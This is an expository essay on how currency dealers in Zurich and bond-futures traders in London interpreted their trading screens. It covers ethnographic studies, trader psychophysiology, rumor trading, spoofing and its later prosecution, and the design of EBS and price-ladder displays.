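This account fits spot trading much better than other kinds. An option trade takes minutes, and the dealer has to think in terms of months and calculate a value. Even in spot trading, a dealer who seems to be just following the market may be acting on an earlier calculation. He can decide at eight in the morning to sell if the dollar falls below 1.4050. If he sees 1.4049 two hours later and sells within a second, an observer may mistake the planned sale for a reflex. Software can carry out the same kind of plan through a "stop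 loss", an instruction to sell automatically once the price drops below a set limit.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger also try to explain why dealers find it so hard to look away from the screen. They borrow from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan the idea that desire keeps moving on to new objects because none satisfies it for long. They argue that a market suits this sort of desire because it is never complete. The screen shows the current price clearly but not where it will go next, and each answer raises another question.

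Traders also have plainer reasons to keep watching. The bank gave each trader a target for the year, based on his past earnings and the condition of the market, and he could check how he stood after every trade. One trader, quoted from a book of interviews, said he would do the job for nothing, but also that his employers had vastly underpaid him for the money he had produced.

### Eyes on the screen, ears on the room

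Dealers watched the worldwide market on their screens while listening to the room. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call this a "face-to-screen" situation and note that it put many of the dealers back to back.

Sound is useful in the dealing room because dealers can listen while watching their own prices. The Reuters system beeped when a price request came in and showed the request in a window visible to everyone dealing in that currency, so a colleague could step in when several calls came at once. Dealers also overheard one another's conversations and shouted questions. They heard groans and curses addressed to nobody, which Goffman called response cries, though these conveyed very little detail.

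Each dealer handled only one major currency pair, so it was useful to overhear the others. Suppose the dealer in dollars against francs calls out that a large American bank has just sold him dollars. His neighbor, who trades dollars against marks, learns of the sale sooner than he could have from his screens and can lower his own bid before the same bank rings him.

Dealers also picked up one another's moods, which was partly why they sat close together. A former trader whom Knorr Cetina and Bruegger quote described the floor as moving with the market "as if roped together". The chief trader in Zurich sat next to the star dealer, who traded dollars against francs and might turn over several billion dollars in a day. Colleagues admired him for holding a position long after others had given up, and they measured themselves against him. One chief trader complained that if the dollar-franc dealer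 behaved like a pig, everyone would do the same within two months.

Chief traders tried to control this by encouraging dealers who had lost heart after a run of losses and by limiting the risks dealers could take after a lucky streak. These efforts suggest that dealers absorbed more than facts from what went on around them. Excitement on the floor may mean that something important has happened, or only that somebody influential is excited.

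### A community of time

Dealers on different floors could not hear one another's rooms, but they saw prices change at the same moment. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger think this joined them in a "community of time". They draw on Alfred Schutz's example of two people watching a bird in flight. Neither knows what the other is thinking, but each can tell that the other is following the bird too, and for Schutz this is enough for either to say that "we" saw it.

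Schutz assumed the two people were in the same place. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger drop that condition, because a dealer in Zurich and a dealer in London can follow the same price step by step from different countries. Neither sees the other watching, but each has good reason to believe the other is, since both have money at stake. They also see signs of each other on the screen, in price requests, messages and price changes. Option dealers also discussed their intentions, by phone or typed message, with the desks that took over their global book in the evening and handed it back in the morning.

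Scheduled announcements coordinate dealers more closely. Governments and central banks publish unemployment figures, measures of consumer confidence and interest rate decisions at times they announce in advance, so dealers all over the world know the minute each will appear. Dealers pay closer attention as the time approaches, and their trading may depend on the result. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger suggest that the shared excitement itself helps to bind dealers together, as the sociologist Émile Durkheim thought it did in other groups.

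Dealers who know when an announcement is due can also do much of their thinking beforehand. If most of them expect the United States to raise interest rates, those who want dollars buy before the decision, and the dollar may already have risen by the time the central bank confirms it. Dealers then react to the difference between the decision and what they expected. A dealer can decide in advance to buy dollars if the rise is bigger than expected and sell if there is none, so when the headline appears he only has to compare two numbers. This works fairly only if officials prevent leaks and release the news to everyone at once, and Knorr Cetina and Bruegger point out that the market relies on officials being willing to do so.

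Afterwards dealers, analysts and television commentators talk about what the number meant. They arrive at a story about where the currency is heading, and dealers use it to interpret smaller events until new data or an unexpected event changes it.

"Community" may sound too warm for dealers who may be betting against each other. When they watch the dollar fall, those who are short dollars gain and those who are long lose. Dealers did expect some solidarity, however. A market maker was supposed to quote prices to others even when it did not suit him, so that they would quote to him. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger reprint an exchange from the 1996 code of conduct of the international dealers' association in which this reciprocity broke down. Two dealers had just agreed an option on 10 million francs, and the caller then asked for a price in 3 million marks. The other dealer had nothing to offer.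 The caller asked whether he had ever heard of reciprocity and threatened to cancel the first deal. When the other dealer still refused, the caller declared their business relationship over.

### Warnings and guesses in the typed records

In the 15 million dollar trade of November 1996, the London dealer asked to sell only after the Zurich dealer had warned him about lower rates. The London dealer may already have decided to sell, but the order matters because he could still act on the warning. If the dollar had fallen ten pips before the Zurich dealer could sell the dollars on, he would have lost 15,000 francs by being friendly.

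Knorr Cetina and Bruegger compare such information to a gift. Nobody pays for it immediately, but the giver expects something in return later. In this case, part of the return came immediately, through what the trade revealed about the American bank. Other dealers would have to infer this later from the price, if they could at all.

The Zurich dealer's remarks after the deal were not equally reliable. He knew what his own floor was buying, but he was only giving his opinion when he said the mark was close to its peak. He also named another Swiss bank after the word "thinking". Knorr Cetina and Bruegger read this as a report that the bank was selling marks, but the wording sounds more like a guess. The remarks also suggest different movements in the mark, since someone who saw only his floor's purchase might have concluded that it was going up.

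Dealers offered information of this kind before or after a trade, but never between the quote and the answer, probably because a quoted price is at risk during those seconds. Longer exchanges without a trade were most common at the start and end of the day and when business was slow.

Information from another bank's dealer is not fully reliable, because he has a position of his own. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger mention that some market makers deliberately used their deals as signals, to push the price or influence other traders. A dealer who misled his regular contacts would presumably stop hearing from them, so he has more reason to be honest with the people he talks to every day than with anyone else.

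The internal bulletin boards avoided much of this problem because everyone who posted on them worked for the same bank, but their entries were still fragments. The word "already" in the Tokyo rumor about the Bank of France suggests that the writer had expected the bank to intervene. At 7:02 a.m. Zurich reported that the Swiss National Bank was active in francs at 1¼ percent and was being very aggressive, without specifying whether the bank was lending or borrowing. At 7:19 London added that it had bought 50 million marks against francs for the proprietary desk of a Scandinavian bank.

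A trader in Zurich told the researchers that he could learn the currency and the amount from a message like the last one, but not the price or the buyer's name. To use the message, he also had to guess whether the Scandinavian desk had finished buying or would buy more.

### Measuring traders and asking them

Nearly everything so far comes from one research team and the dealers who talked to it. Other researchers have studied the subject with instruments and questionnaires.

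In *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing*, Lo and Repin (2002) recorded skin conductance, blood pulse and other signals from ten professional securities traders while they traded. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly under stress or excitement. They also recorded live prices, so they could compare each trader's physical responses with what the market was doing. Skin responses were significantly correlated with short-lived market events, and changes in the heart and blood vessels were correlated with volatility, meaning how much prices were moving.

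Ten people is a small sample. Singh, Xu and colleagues later followed 55 traders at one large financial institution through their normal hours for five days and interviewed them afterwards. In *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing* (2022), they combine heart rate, skin conductance and other signals into a single measure of activation, meant to pick up excitement, stress and irritation. They conclude that activation plays a prominent role in how professionals deal with financial risk.

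These studies support the claim that traders respond physically to what appears on their screens. The Zurich dealers had described losses as physical attacks ("I got hammered", "I got killed"), which suggested the same thing. But a racing pulse during a volatile spell could be a reaction to prices that have already moved. To find out whether a feeling for the market helps a dealer anticipate it, researchers would have to compare his bodily state just before a price change with the change itself, and check whether he made money by acting on the feeling.

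For *Information sources, news, and rumors in financial markets* (2004), Oberlechner and Hocking surveyed 321 traders and 63 financial journalists from leading banks and news providers in the European currency market. The traders rated the speed of news and its expected effect on other participants as more important than how accurate it seemed. An earlier article, *Evaluation of Currencies in the Foreign Exchange Market* (2001), also uses answers from 321 currency traders, in Austria, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Both articles very likely draw on the same survey, which would date it to about the time of the Zurich fieldwork.

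Putting speed ahead of accuracy can make sense for a dealer with a short horizon. For example, a false report might circulate that a central bank is buying dollars. The first dealer to see it buys 10 million dollars at 1.4062 francs each. Others follow and push the price up to 1.4072, and he sells to one of them. By the time the bank denies the report, he has made 10,000 francs, and the dealer who bought from him takes the loss. He could profit from a false report because he correctly anticipated how other dealers would react to it.

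Traders might behave differently at their desks than their questionnaire answers suggest, but price data give some reassurance. *Trading European Central Bank rumours on the EUR-USD exchange rate market* (Roodbar, Metcalf and Casalin, 2019) uses 420 days of minute-by-minute euro-dollar rates and identifies when 63 rumors of forthcoming European Central Bank action arrived. Intraday volatility rose when they did. Currency traders therefore seem to act on unconfirmed reports, although the rise in volatility does not show whether the first to act profited.

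### When everyone draws on the same signals

Oberlechner and Hocking's other main finding is that traders and journalists each rated the other group as their most important source of information. This is the more troubling finding for anyone who tries to read the market from a screen. Suppose a dealer tells a reporter that he has heard of heavy dollar buying. The reporter writes this up, dealers elsewhere read the report and buy, and the price rises. The first dealer sees the rise and feels more confident in what he had heard, even though nobody has learned anything new since he spoke to the reporter.

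Dealers try to infer from prices what other people know, and they have good reason to. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. But dealers' inferences are much less reliable when that knowledge all comes from one source.

A little arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose the dollar is equally likely to rise or fall over the next hour, and five dealers each have a separate source that is right 60 percent of the time. If all five buy dollars, the probability of a rise is

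0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.0778 / 0.0880 ≈ 88 percent.

Now suppose all five are acting on the same headline, which is also right 60 percent of the time. They buy just as many dollars and the price on the screen may move just as far, but the probability of a rise is still only 60 percent. A sixth dealer who sees only the price can't tell whether the five had separate sources or shared one. If he assumes the sources were separate and buys too, he makes a rise look even more likely to a seventh.

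One of the traders in Zurich said that when he traded, he tried to find out "where the market hurts". If he and everyone else were long dollars and the dollar would not go any higher, he said, it was going to fall. This can happen without any bad news about the dollar. Somebody sells, and the buyer already has more dollars than he wants, so he sells too. The fall speeds up because so many people have to get out of the same position at once. Stop-loss instructions can make it worse, since each drop in price may set off further sales.

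As a precaution, he imagined the worst case and hedged against it by taking other positions that would gain if his main one lost. This was sensible but hard to do, because the screens showed him only his own position. He had to infer everybody else's from prices, conversations and rumors, much the same signals that had led the others to buy.

The dealers' freedom to form their own views left some room for disagreement. Traders confirmed that the dealing desk and the bank's own speculative position were quite often at odds. Two people on the same floor, reading the same headlines, could bet in opposite directions. Such disagreement is useful as long as they have different reasons for their bets, and would be less useful if everyone on the floor had started to imitate the star dealer.

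## How did bond-futures traders read a screen that showed only numbers?

Traders in German government bond futures had much less to help them interpret a price than the currency dealers in Zurich, who had news, colleagues' reports and typed conversations. In 2000, the futures traders' dealing screens listed the prices at which people were willing to buy and sell and the number of contracts waiting at each price, but no names.

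The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom learned to trade in London on a screen that showed only numbers. Before that, she had worked in Chicago, where futures traders still shouted to one another across a crowded floor. Her book *Out of the Pits* (2006) draws on both places.

### What pit traders could see and hear

Chicago's futures traders stood in pits, rings of steps where everyone could see and hear each other, and called out their bids and offers (also called asks). Zaloom had friends in the city whose son traded at the Chicago Board of Trade, and she asked him for an interview. He told her she had to see the trading for herself and asked whether she could start work on Monday. She began as a runner, carrying customers' paper orders to the pits.

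The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who visited the same exchange in 1999, describes the traders' hand signals in his London Review of Books review of *Out of the Pits*. A palm turned inwards meant a bid, and a palm turned outwards meant an offer. Fingers showed the quantity and the last digits of the price, with a clenched fist for zero. Traders left out the leading digits, which everyone knew, just as the Zurich dealers did in their typed quotes.

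Pit traders dealt in numbers too, but each number came from a person they could see. The same people faced one another for years and knew who traded hundreds of contracts at a time and who traded five. Brokers with large customer orders stood on the top step, as did traders rich enough to take on those orders. A trader might glimpse a clerk signaling a big order, notice a neighbor fidgeting, or hear a voice go from what Zaloom calls "controlled loud" to "panic loud". A former trader quoted in MacKenzie's *Mechanizing the Merc* (2015) remembers brokers shouting "ten at five, I need these". Ten was the number of contracts for sale and five was the last digit of the price. From "I need these", other traders could tell that the broker badly needed to sell.

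Zaloom's *Ambiguous Numbers* (2003) argues that pits and screens both present the market as numbers that traders have to interpret, but that each technology presents them differently, which changes how traders work. On a screen, a broker's ten contracts might be part of a total of 240 at the same price. The total is more exact than anything a pit trader could have worked out from the shouting, but it doesn't show the broker's urgency.

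### The dealing room next door

The London futures exchange, LIFFE, closed its pits in 2000. A trading firm from Chicago, which Zaloom calls Perkins Silver, had opened a dealing room next door. Its managers hoped to win 5 to 10 percent of the business on Eurex, the German-Swiss electronic exchange. One of them said that with a larger share they would be trading with themselves.

Zaloom joined in mid-September 2000 with a small class of recruits, mostly university graduates in their early twenties. About sixty traders were already at their terminals. Many had come from LIFFE's pits or lost jobs as currency dealers, and most traded with the firm's money and kept a percentage of their profits.

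The managers hired women, graduates and people from ethnic minorities because they expected them to read the market in different ways. But the recruits all had the same training and saw the same numbers, so their different backgrounds did not give any of them a separate source of information.

The recruits spent their mornings in class and their afternoons on a simulator, buying and selling cotton futures in New York and London. Later they practiced on recorded prices from LIFFE. They learned what a bond was but little about valuing one. The managers thought a good trader could deal in any product, so they cared more about skill in speculation than knowledge of German government debt.

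Former pit traders found the change hard. Freddie, who had traded on the LIFFE floor, estimated that 40 percent of his friends there had tried screen trading and that 85 percent of those had given up, which would leave about 6 percent of the group still trading on screen. His own best month on the screen, a recent one, had made him 800 pounds. One of the managers put the success rate at 5 to 10 percent. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are guesses, and Freddie was struggling himself.

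### Scalping and spreading

Perkins Silver taught two techniques. A scalper trades a single contract, either buying because he expects the price to rise shortly or trying to buy at the bid and sell at the offer. Most of the firm's traders were spreaders, who trade two related contracts in opposite directions. They used futures on ten-year, five-year and two-year German government bonds, which they called the Bund, the Bobl and the "Shaz".

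Longer bonds have more volatile prices. Zaloom explains this by saying that more can change in the economy over ten years than over two. There is also a mechanical reason. A change in yields affects the value of every remaining payment, and a ten-year bond has more payments further in the future. A spreader uses the steadier contract to limit what he can lose on the more volatile one.

The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose each contract covers bonds with a face value of 100,000 euros, and prices are per 100 euros of face value. The smallest price step, or tick, is 0.01, so one tick on one contract is worth

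100,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 10 euros.

Suppose also that the Bund usually moves two ticks for each tick in the Bobl. A trader thinks the Bund is a little too cheap compared with the Bobl. He buys 10 Bunds at 106.00 and sells 20 Bobls at 104.00, twice as many because each Bobl moves half as far.

Yields then rise and both prices fall. The Bobl drops four ticks to 103.96, so he gains 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 euros on the contracts he sold. His overall result depends on how far the Bund falls.

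| Fall in the Bund | Result on 10 Bunds | Result on 20 Bobls | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 ticks | −600 euros | +800 euros | +200 euros |
| 8 ticks | −800 euros | +800 euros | 0 |
| 11 ticks | −1,100 euros | +800 euros | −300 euros |

If the Bund falls by the usual eight ticks, he breaks even. If he was right that it was cheap, it falls less and he makes money even though bond prices went down. If he was wrong, he loses 300 euros, compared with 1,100 if he had bought Bunds alone. The protection depends on the two-to-one ratio, which can change from one day to the next.

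Zaloom says the idea of spreading takes no more than a day or two to grasp, and the firm gave traders who were slower at arithmetic "cheat sheets" for working out the initial position. Carrying out the trade was harder, because a spreader has to watch two contracts at once and trade in both. If he has bought his Bunds and the Bobl moves before he can sell it, he temporarily holds Bunds with no offsetting position.

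### Two mouse buttons

MacKenzie describes the futures trader's display as two colored bars moving up and down the screen, red for offers and blue for bids. Each bar is divided into the prices at which trading is possible, and a constantly changing number shows the quantity waiting at each price. This list of waiting orders is the order book, and the quantity available at each price is its depth. A box beside the bars shows the price of the last trade. In one system he mentions in *Humming the Wedding March*, a draft of his review, the box turned green if the last price was higher than the one before, red if it was lower, and stayed white if it was the same.

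At Perkins Silver, traders acted on these numbers with a mouse. The left button joined the bid or offer, adding the trader's order to those already waiting at that price. The right button traded immediately against the waiting orders. Clicking on the bid with the left button therefore placed an order to buy, while clicking on it with the right button sold immediately.

Suppose again that the Bund is at the invented prices of 106.00 bid and 106.01 offered. A trader means to join the bid for 10 contracts at 106.00, but he presses the right-hand button and sells 10 instead, which leaves him short when he wanted to be long. If he buys them back immediately at 106.01, the mistake costs him 100 euros (10 contracts × 1 tick × 10 euros per tick). If the offer has risen to 106.06 by the time he gets out, it costs him 600 euros, and he has also missed the rise he wanted to profit from.

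Two opposite commands lay under neighboring fingers, so a trader could act very fast, but a tiny slip of the hand could make him do the opposite of what he intended. The traders called this "fat-fingering". Recruits had to concentrate hard at first to avoid it, and even experienced traders sometimes did it and cried out in disgust.

Zaloom describes reading the screen and using the mouse as parts of one skill. A trader had to spot an opportunity and click before it disappeared. One manager advised recruits to play video games in their own time, and Zaloom thought the simulator improved their hand-eye coordination and taught them to focus. With practice, a trader looking at 300 contracts bid at 106.00 would see a chance to join the bidding or sell with one click, much as one of the Zurich dealers saw places to buy and places to sell.

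### From 471 to 971

If the number of contracts bid for at one price jumped from 471 to 971, the traders Zaloom worked with took it as a sign that a big player had arrived. Small traders come and go in small, uneven amounts, so an increase of exactly 500 looked like one person's decision. A sudden drop of the same size suggested that the big player had left.

They also attributed a nationality to the traders on the other side of the market. From 7 a.m. until 1 p.m. London time, they thought of their opponents as "the Germans", whom they considered dishonest and inflexible. At 1 p.m., which was 7 a.m. in Chicago, "Chicago" joined in. They admired the Chicago traders' aggressive style and found the market more interesting in the afternoon. Several of the best earners didn't come to work until shortly before 1 p.m. One of them, Pat, whose screen saver read "I've cleaned up", arrived after noon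 and left by three.

The traders got some of their clues from outside the screen. A cable linked the room to the bond pits in Chicago, and a man with a Midwestern accent read out bids, offers and final prices over a loudspeaker. Occasionally he named a bank. Merrill Lynch always seemed to be selling, so "Merrill's a seller" became a running joke in the room. A bank's predictability is also useful to anyone trading against it.

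Some of these inferences were better founded than others. Chicago's trading day did begin at one o'clock London time, and traders could see volumes rise then, but they could not see national character in the numbers. They suspected the Germans of getting inside information from Germany's central bank because of when prices moved. German dealers might have moved prices at those times because they were at their desks and following the German news. Fieldwork shows what traders believed about their opponents, but measuring how often they were right would require comparing their guesses with the exchange's records of who placed which orders.

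In some other markets with anonymous screens, according to MacKenzie's review, traders identify themselves on purpose by bidding for, say, 10,000,467 shares instead of 10,000,000. The last three digits serve as a code name. MacKenzie's *How Algorithms Interact* (2019) recounts Alex Preda's observations of people who trade electronically, often alone. They try to work out whether an order comes from an individual, an institution or a computer program, and they sometimes address these absent opponents aloud as "guys" and "dudes".

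### The spoofer

The character the traders most wanted to spot was one they called a spoofer, an anonymous trader who places large orders he does not want anyone to fill. Suppose he owns 50 Bunds and would like a better price than the current bid of 106.00. He enters bids for 1,000 contracts at 105.99, just below the market. Other traders see the 1,000, conclude that somebody wants a lot of Bunds, and start buying. When the bid reaches 106.03, he sells his 50 contracts and cancels the 1,000. With the same invented tick value as before, he has gained

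50 × 3 × 10 = 1,500 euros

over what he would have received at the start.

A trader who recognized the spoofing could "ride the spoofer's tail" by buying early and selling before the large bids vanished. A braver trader could sell into the bids. The spoofer would then have to cancel quickly or end up owning up to 1,000 contracts and losing up to 10,000 euros on each further tick down. The seller was betting that the spoofer would be the first to lose his nerve, run out of capital or reach his firm's limits.

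A bid for 1,000 contracts looks the same on the screen whether it comes from a pension fund that wants them or a spoofer who does not. In a pit, traders could look at the person bidding, although a good bluffer could still fool them. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that Chicago's pit traders admired a successful spoofer the way poker players admire a skilled bluffer.

MacKenzie, citing Zaloom and the sociologist Jakob Arnoldi, writes that this tolerance continued in the early years of electronic trading. The law has since become much stricter. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, made criminal cases easier to win, and the first prosecution for spoofing began in October 2014. British regulators have also acted against spoofing on Eurex, the exchange where the Perkins Silver traders dealt. The Financial Conduct Authority banned traders in Italian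 government bond futures who had placed and cancelled large orders while they had small orders on the opposite side. The traders argued that this was a legitimate strategy, but in *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* (2025) the Upper Tribunal dismissed their challenges to the bans.

### Drawing the traders on the screen

A few years before Zaloom's fieldwork, two researchers at the Wharton School proposed making the people in the market visible on screen. Parikh and Lohse (1995), in *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading*, compared the pits of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange with Globex, the exchange's electronic system. The pits handled more than 550,000 contracts a day and Globex 6,000. They thought the main reason was that Globex left out what traders learned from one another, such as how noisy the pit was, who was bidding, and what people's behavior revealed about their intentions.

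They quote a story by Leo Melamed, a leader of the exchange, to show what was missing. A large trader, A, walks into a pit after the price has fallen for half an hour. Everyone knows he has been buying recently. Trader B, who is short, expects A to go on buying and buys too, to secure some of his profit. Trader C, who is long and losing money, expects A to sell and so sells first. Trader D buys a contract or two, hoping to resell them at a higher price. Trader E cannot tell what A will do and hurries to hedge. A may then leave without trading.

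Melamed told the story to show that the sight of one man could set off a lot of trading. It also suggests that faces were no easier to read than numbers. All four traders knew who A was and what he had done, but they disagreed about what he would do next. B and C both seem to have concluded whatever their own positions made them hope or fear.

Parikh and Lohse proposed a picture of a pit with an icon for every trader who had an order waiting. Each icon would show the trader's initials, price and quantity, and would be white for a buyer and black for a seller. Traders who did more business would move toward the center. To trade with someone, the user would click on that person's icon. The paper describes a prototype still in development and reports no trial with traders.

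The trading volumes are also weaker evidence than they look. Globex operated only after the pits had closed, and MacKenzie explains that the exchange's members had approved it on condition that it never compete with the pits for the same contracts during the day. Any system would have had low volumes under that rule. The two researchers acknowledge that the hours played a part but attribute the low volumes mostly to the lack of human contact. They also thought it would be difficult to enter 60 trades an hour on Globex, the average for a floor trader. But by their own figures an order took five to ten seconds to enter, so 60 would take ten minutes at most.

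The Chicago Board of Trade had already tried something very similar with Aurora, a project it announced in 1989 and planned with Apple and two other companies. Traders would have appeared as icons in a simulated pit, and a user could have picked a trading partner with a click. The Board gave up the project because the international data links of the time could not carry the position of every icon.

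Globex showed no names partly because its backers preferred it that way. Melamed had changed his mind about automation in 1986 and led the push to build Globex. By then he was increasingly at odds with groups of brokers whom many suspected of steering good orders to one another. Don Serpico, who ran the exchange's information systems, said of the Board of Trade's design that "they wanted to pick their brother-in-law". On Globex the first order to arrive at a price traded first, whoever had sent it. Parikh and Lohse wanted to restore names as useful information, but brokers also needed names to favor their friends.

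Chicago's pits emptied in the years after 2000 as trading moved to screens that showed only an anonymous list of prices. Parikh and Lohse had expected traders to be slow to accept electronic systems until the screens conveyed more of what went on in a pit, but customers liked the cheap, direct access. Traders could buy software that turned the pace of trading into simulated pit noise, though MacKenzie remarks that it could seem too poor a substitute. Trading could evidently go on without the faces and voices, although many of the people who had made their living in the pits needed them.

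### London and Zurich

Zaloom's findings agree with Knorr Cetina's on the main point, that a trading screen does more than display a market located elsewhere. After LIFFE's floor closed, the market in Bund futures could be found only in the exchange's electronic order book. In *Tools of the Trade* (2004), Beunza and Stark call Knorr Cetina and Bruegger's insight pathbreaking, but they treat electronic markets as only one of the things that changed finance, alongside mathematical formulas, data and the computers to process them.

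The traders Knorr Cetina and Zaloom studied personified the market differently. One of Knorr Cetina's Zurich traders spoke of it as a single "greater being", while Zaloom's traders at Perkins Silver divided it into Germans, Chicagoans, big players and spoofers. Some of this difference may come from the researchers' methods. Knorr Cetina asked a trader in an interview what the market was, and Zaloom listened to traders joking and complaining as they worked. The same trader could easily say that the market was nervous and, a minute later, that Chicago was selling.

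Knorr Cetina describes a scopic system as gathering up a scattered world and making more of it visible, whereas former pit traders felt that the screen had taken most of their world away. Both can be right, because each new screen showed currency dealers more than they had been able to learn by telephone, while pit traders had started with most of their market standing in front of them. The graduates at Perkins Silver had no memories of the pit, and one of them, a young man trained in math and science, struck Zaloom as a natural at screen trading.

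In one respect, Perkins Silver fits Knorr Cetina's idea of a flow market better than the Zurich banks do. Its futures traders had no contacts they could type to on their dealing screens, as the Zurich dealers did. A shared display was almost all that connected them to the people on the other side of their trades, yet they kept asking who those people were.

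## How do the rules of a trading display decide what a dealer notices?

The traders at Perkins Silver had to guess who was behind an order because the exchange's designers had decided not to show names. An electronic market needs trading rules, which decide who trades with whom and at what price, and display rules, which decide how much of this a dealer can see. Exchanges often change both at once, so when dealers then behave differently, it can be hard to tell whether they are responding to what they now see or to what they are now allowed to do.

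### From five orders to two prices

The electronic brokers of the 1990s reduced many banks' orders to a single best bid and ask, shown without the banks' names. The software ranked buy orders from the highest price down and sell orders from the lowest price up, then added up the amounts waiting at the best price on each side. Orders at worse prices stayed in the system but did not appear on the screen.

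Suppose five banks have entered orders in dollars against francs.

| Bank | Order | Price | Amount | What the dealer sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Buy | 1.4062 | 5 million | Bid 1.4062 for 8 million (with B) |
| B | Buy | 1.4062 | 3 million | Bid 1.4062 for 8 million (with A) |
| C | Buy | 1.4061 | 20 million | Nothing |
| D | Sell | 1.4064 | 2 million | Ask 1.4064 for 2 million |
| E | Sell | 1.4065 | 40 million | Nothing |

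The full book has orders to buy 28 million dollars and sell 42 million, which suggests a fall. But on the screen, buyers want four times as many dollars as sellers are offering, so a dealer might buy in the hope of a rise. He sees Bank E's offer of 40 million at 1.4065 only after somebody buys Bank D's 2 million.

The hidden orders also affect what he pays. If he needs 12 million dollars, he can buy 2 million at 1.4064 and the other 10 million at 1.4065, which costs him

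10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 francs

more than the displayed price suggests. If Bank E had asked for 1.4075 instead, the extra cost would have been 11,000 francs, and his screen would have looked exactly the same beforehand.

Bank E benefits because other dealers can't see its 40 million dollars and sell ahead of it. A bank that had to show its whole order might not enter it at all, or might enter it in small pieces. So banks may put more into the book when the display shows less of it. The primary dealers used a similar argument in 1987 to defend blind trading in government bonds.

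### What the EBS workstation shows now

Dealers on EBS can see more today, according to the *EBS Workstation User Guide* (2025) from CME Group, the Chicago exchange company that now owns EBS. The standard panel for a currency pair has two price buttons on each side. The inner button shows the best price available to the dealer, with the amount at that price beside it. Dealers can also display the amount at the next price.

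If the dealer sets the outer button to an amount, it shows the price at which he could trade all of it. If he sets it to a distance from the best price, it shows how much he could trade within that distance. With the amount set to 25 million dollars in the example above, the selling side would show 1.4061, so he would know there was a large bid just behind the best one. But he would learn this only with the right settings. With the amount set to 5 million and the second quantity switched off, his screen shows no sign of Bank C.

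A dealer may be unable to trade at the best price in the market, because two banks can deal on EBS only if each has agreed to give the other credit. A red figure at the top of the panel shows the best price in the market, and the buttons show the best price from banks with which the dealer's own bank has such an agreement. If Bank D is asking 1.4064 and his bank has no agreement with it, the red figure shows 1.4064 and the button below it shows 1.4065. A dealer at another bank may see 1.4064 in both places at the same moment. The screens that Knorr Cetina describes as identical can therefore differ in the price at which a dealer can trade.

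The displayed amounts can be misleading too. With an "iceberg" order, Bank E could show 5 million of its 40 million dollars and hide the other 35 million, which would still be available to buyers. The panel also doesn't show how many banks have orders at a price. If the bid in the example falls from 8 million to 3 million without a trade, the dealer can't tell whether Bank A has left or a single buyer has become more cautious.

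EBS also checks orders that a dealer enters on a form. An orange warning means that something looks odd, but he can still send the order by pressing Send again. A red error blocks the order until he corrects it. If he enters a buying price above the outer ask, for instance, the form shows "Buy up to?" in orange. A price too far from the market produces a red error, as does an amount above a maximum he has set. CME Group recommends setting this maximum to guard against typing mistakes. When an order has two errors, the form shows only the one that EBS ranks higher, so the dealer may discover the second only after fixing the first.

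A dealer in a hurry can skip the forms by using a setting that sends an order of his usual size at the displayed price with a single click or key press. But he then doesn't see the form on which a warning would have appeared. Even a trader who gets a warning can override it, as one at Citigroup did in 2022.

### Where a click lands

Fat-fingering at Perkins Silver meant pressing the wrong mouse button. A trader can also get a price he did not want even when he presses the right button in the right place.

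Suppose a screen always shows the best ask for Bund futures in the same cell. The price is 106.01, and a trader moves to click on it. Just before he clicks, somebody else buys the last contracts at that price and the cell changes to 106.03, so he buys at 106.03 instead. Assuming a tick is worth 10 euros, the change costs him 10 contracts × 2 ticks × 10 euros = 200 euros.

According to the law firm Haynes Boone, two patents from Trading Technologies, a maker of trading software, address this problem. The company's display, which traders call a price ladder, keeps a column of prices still and shows the amounts of buy and sell orders beside them. When the market rises, the orders move up the column.

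| Price | Before the rise | After the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 106.04 | 180 offered | 180 offered |
| 106.03 | 220 offered | 220 offered |
| 106.02 | 90 offered | None |
| 106.01 | 40 offered | 60 bid |
| 106.00 | 300 bid | 300 bid |

A trader who clicks to buy in the 106.01 row sends an order at 106.01 whether or not the market has moved. If it has risen, his order joins the 60 bids already there. He avoids paying two ticks too much, but he doesn't have his contracts, and he may never get them if the price keeps rising. This suits someone who wants to buy cheaply, but not someone who is short and losing money with every tick, who may rather buy at a bad price than not buy at all.

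The ladder also makes a price change easier to see, because the whole group of orders shifts up or down, rather than one number replacing another in a fixed cell. The red and blue bars that MacKenzie watched moving on futures traders' screens seem to have worked the same way.

In *Trading Technologies Intl v. CQG, Inc* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld two Trading Technologies patents against a rival software firm. The patents claimed a display in which bids and asks move along a "common static price axis". According to the National Law Review, the judges thought this improvement had no counterpart in trading before computers and let traders place orders more efficiently and accurately.

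The company did less well with its other designs. The same court rejected three patents on ways to start a trade from a graph of the market, according to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens. In another long dispute, with the brokerage group IBG, a district court let the two ladder patents stand but threw out two others, as the appeal ruling *Brumfield v. IBG LLC* (2024) recounts. The appeals court agreed that those two were invalid, IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Clarifies WesternGeco Approach to Foreign Damages* (2024) reports. The company won $6.6 million for infringement there, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal over damages, according to Law360.

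These rulings are weak evidence about traders' mistakes, because the judges could decide whether someone could patent a screen layout without knowing how often traders hit the wrong price with each layout. The reasoning behind the ladder is convincing, but a proper test would have traders use both layouts in the same fast market and count the errors.

A price ladder shows a limited number of rows, so when the market moves far enough, the best prices move off the top or bottom of the screen. The software then has to shift the whole column. If it does this suddenly, just before the trader clicks, a different price appears under the pointer and the trader may click on the wrong one.

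Another patent, *Repositioning of market information on trading screens*, proposes either keeping the column still until the market has moved beyond a set limit or sliding it gradually into its new position. The gradual slide should distract the trader less and cause fewer mistaken orders, but it may be too slow when prices are moving fast, which is when the trader most needs to see them.

The software described in the same patent also lets a trader choose what stays in the center of the screen, such as the best bid and ask, the last price traded, or an average of prices over the past ten days. Two traders with the same orders on their ladders could therefore see different parts of the market.

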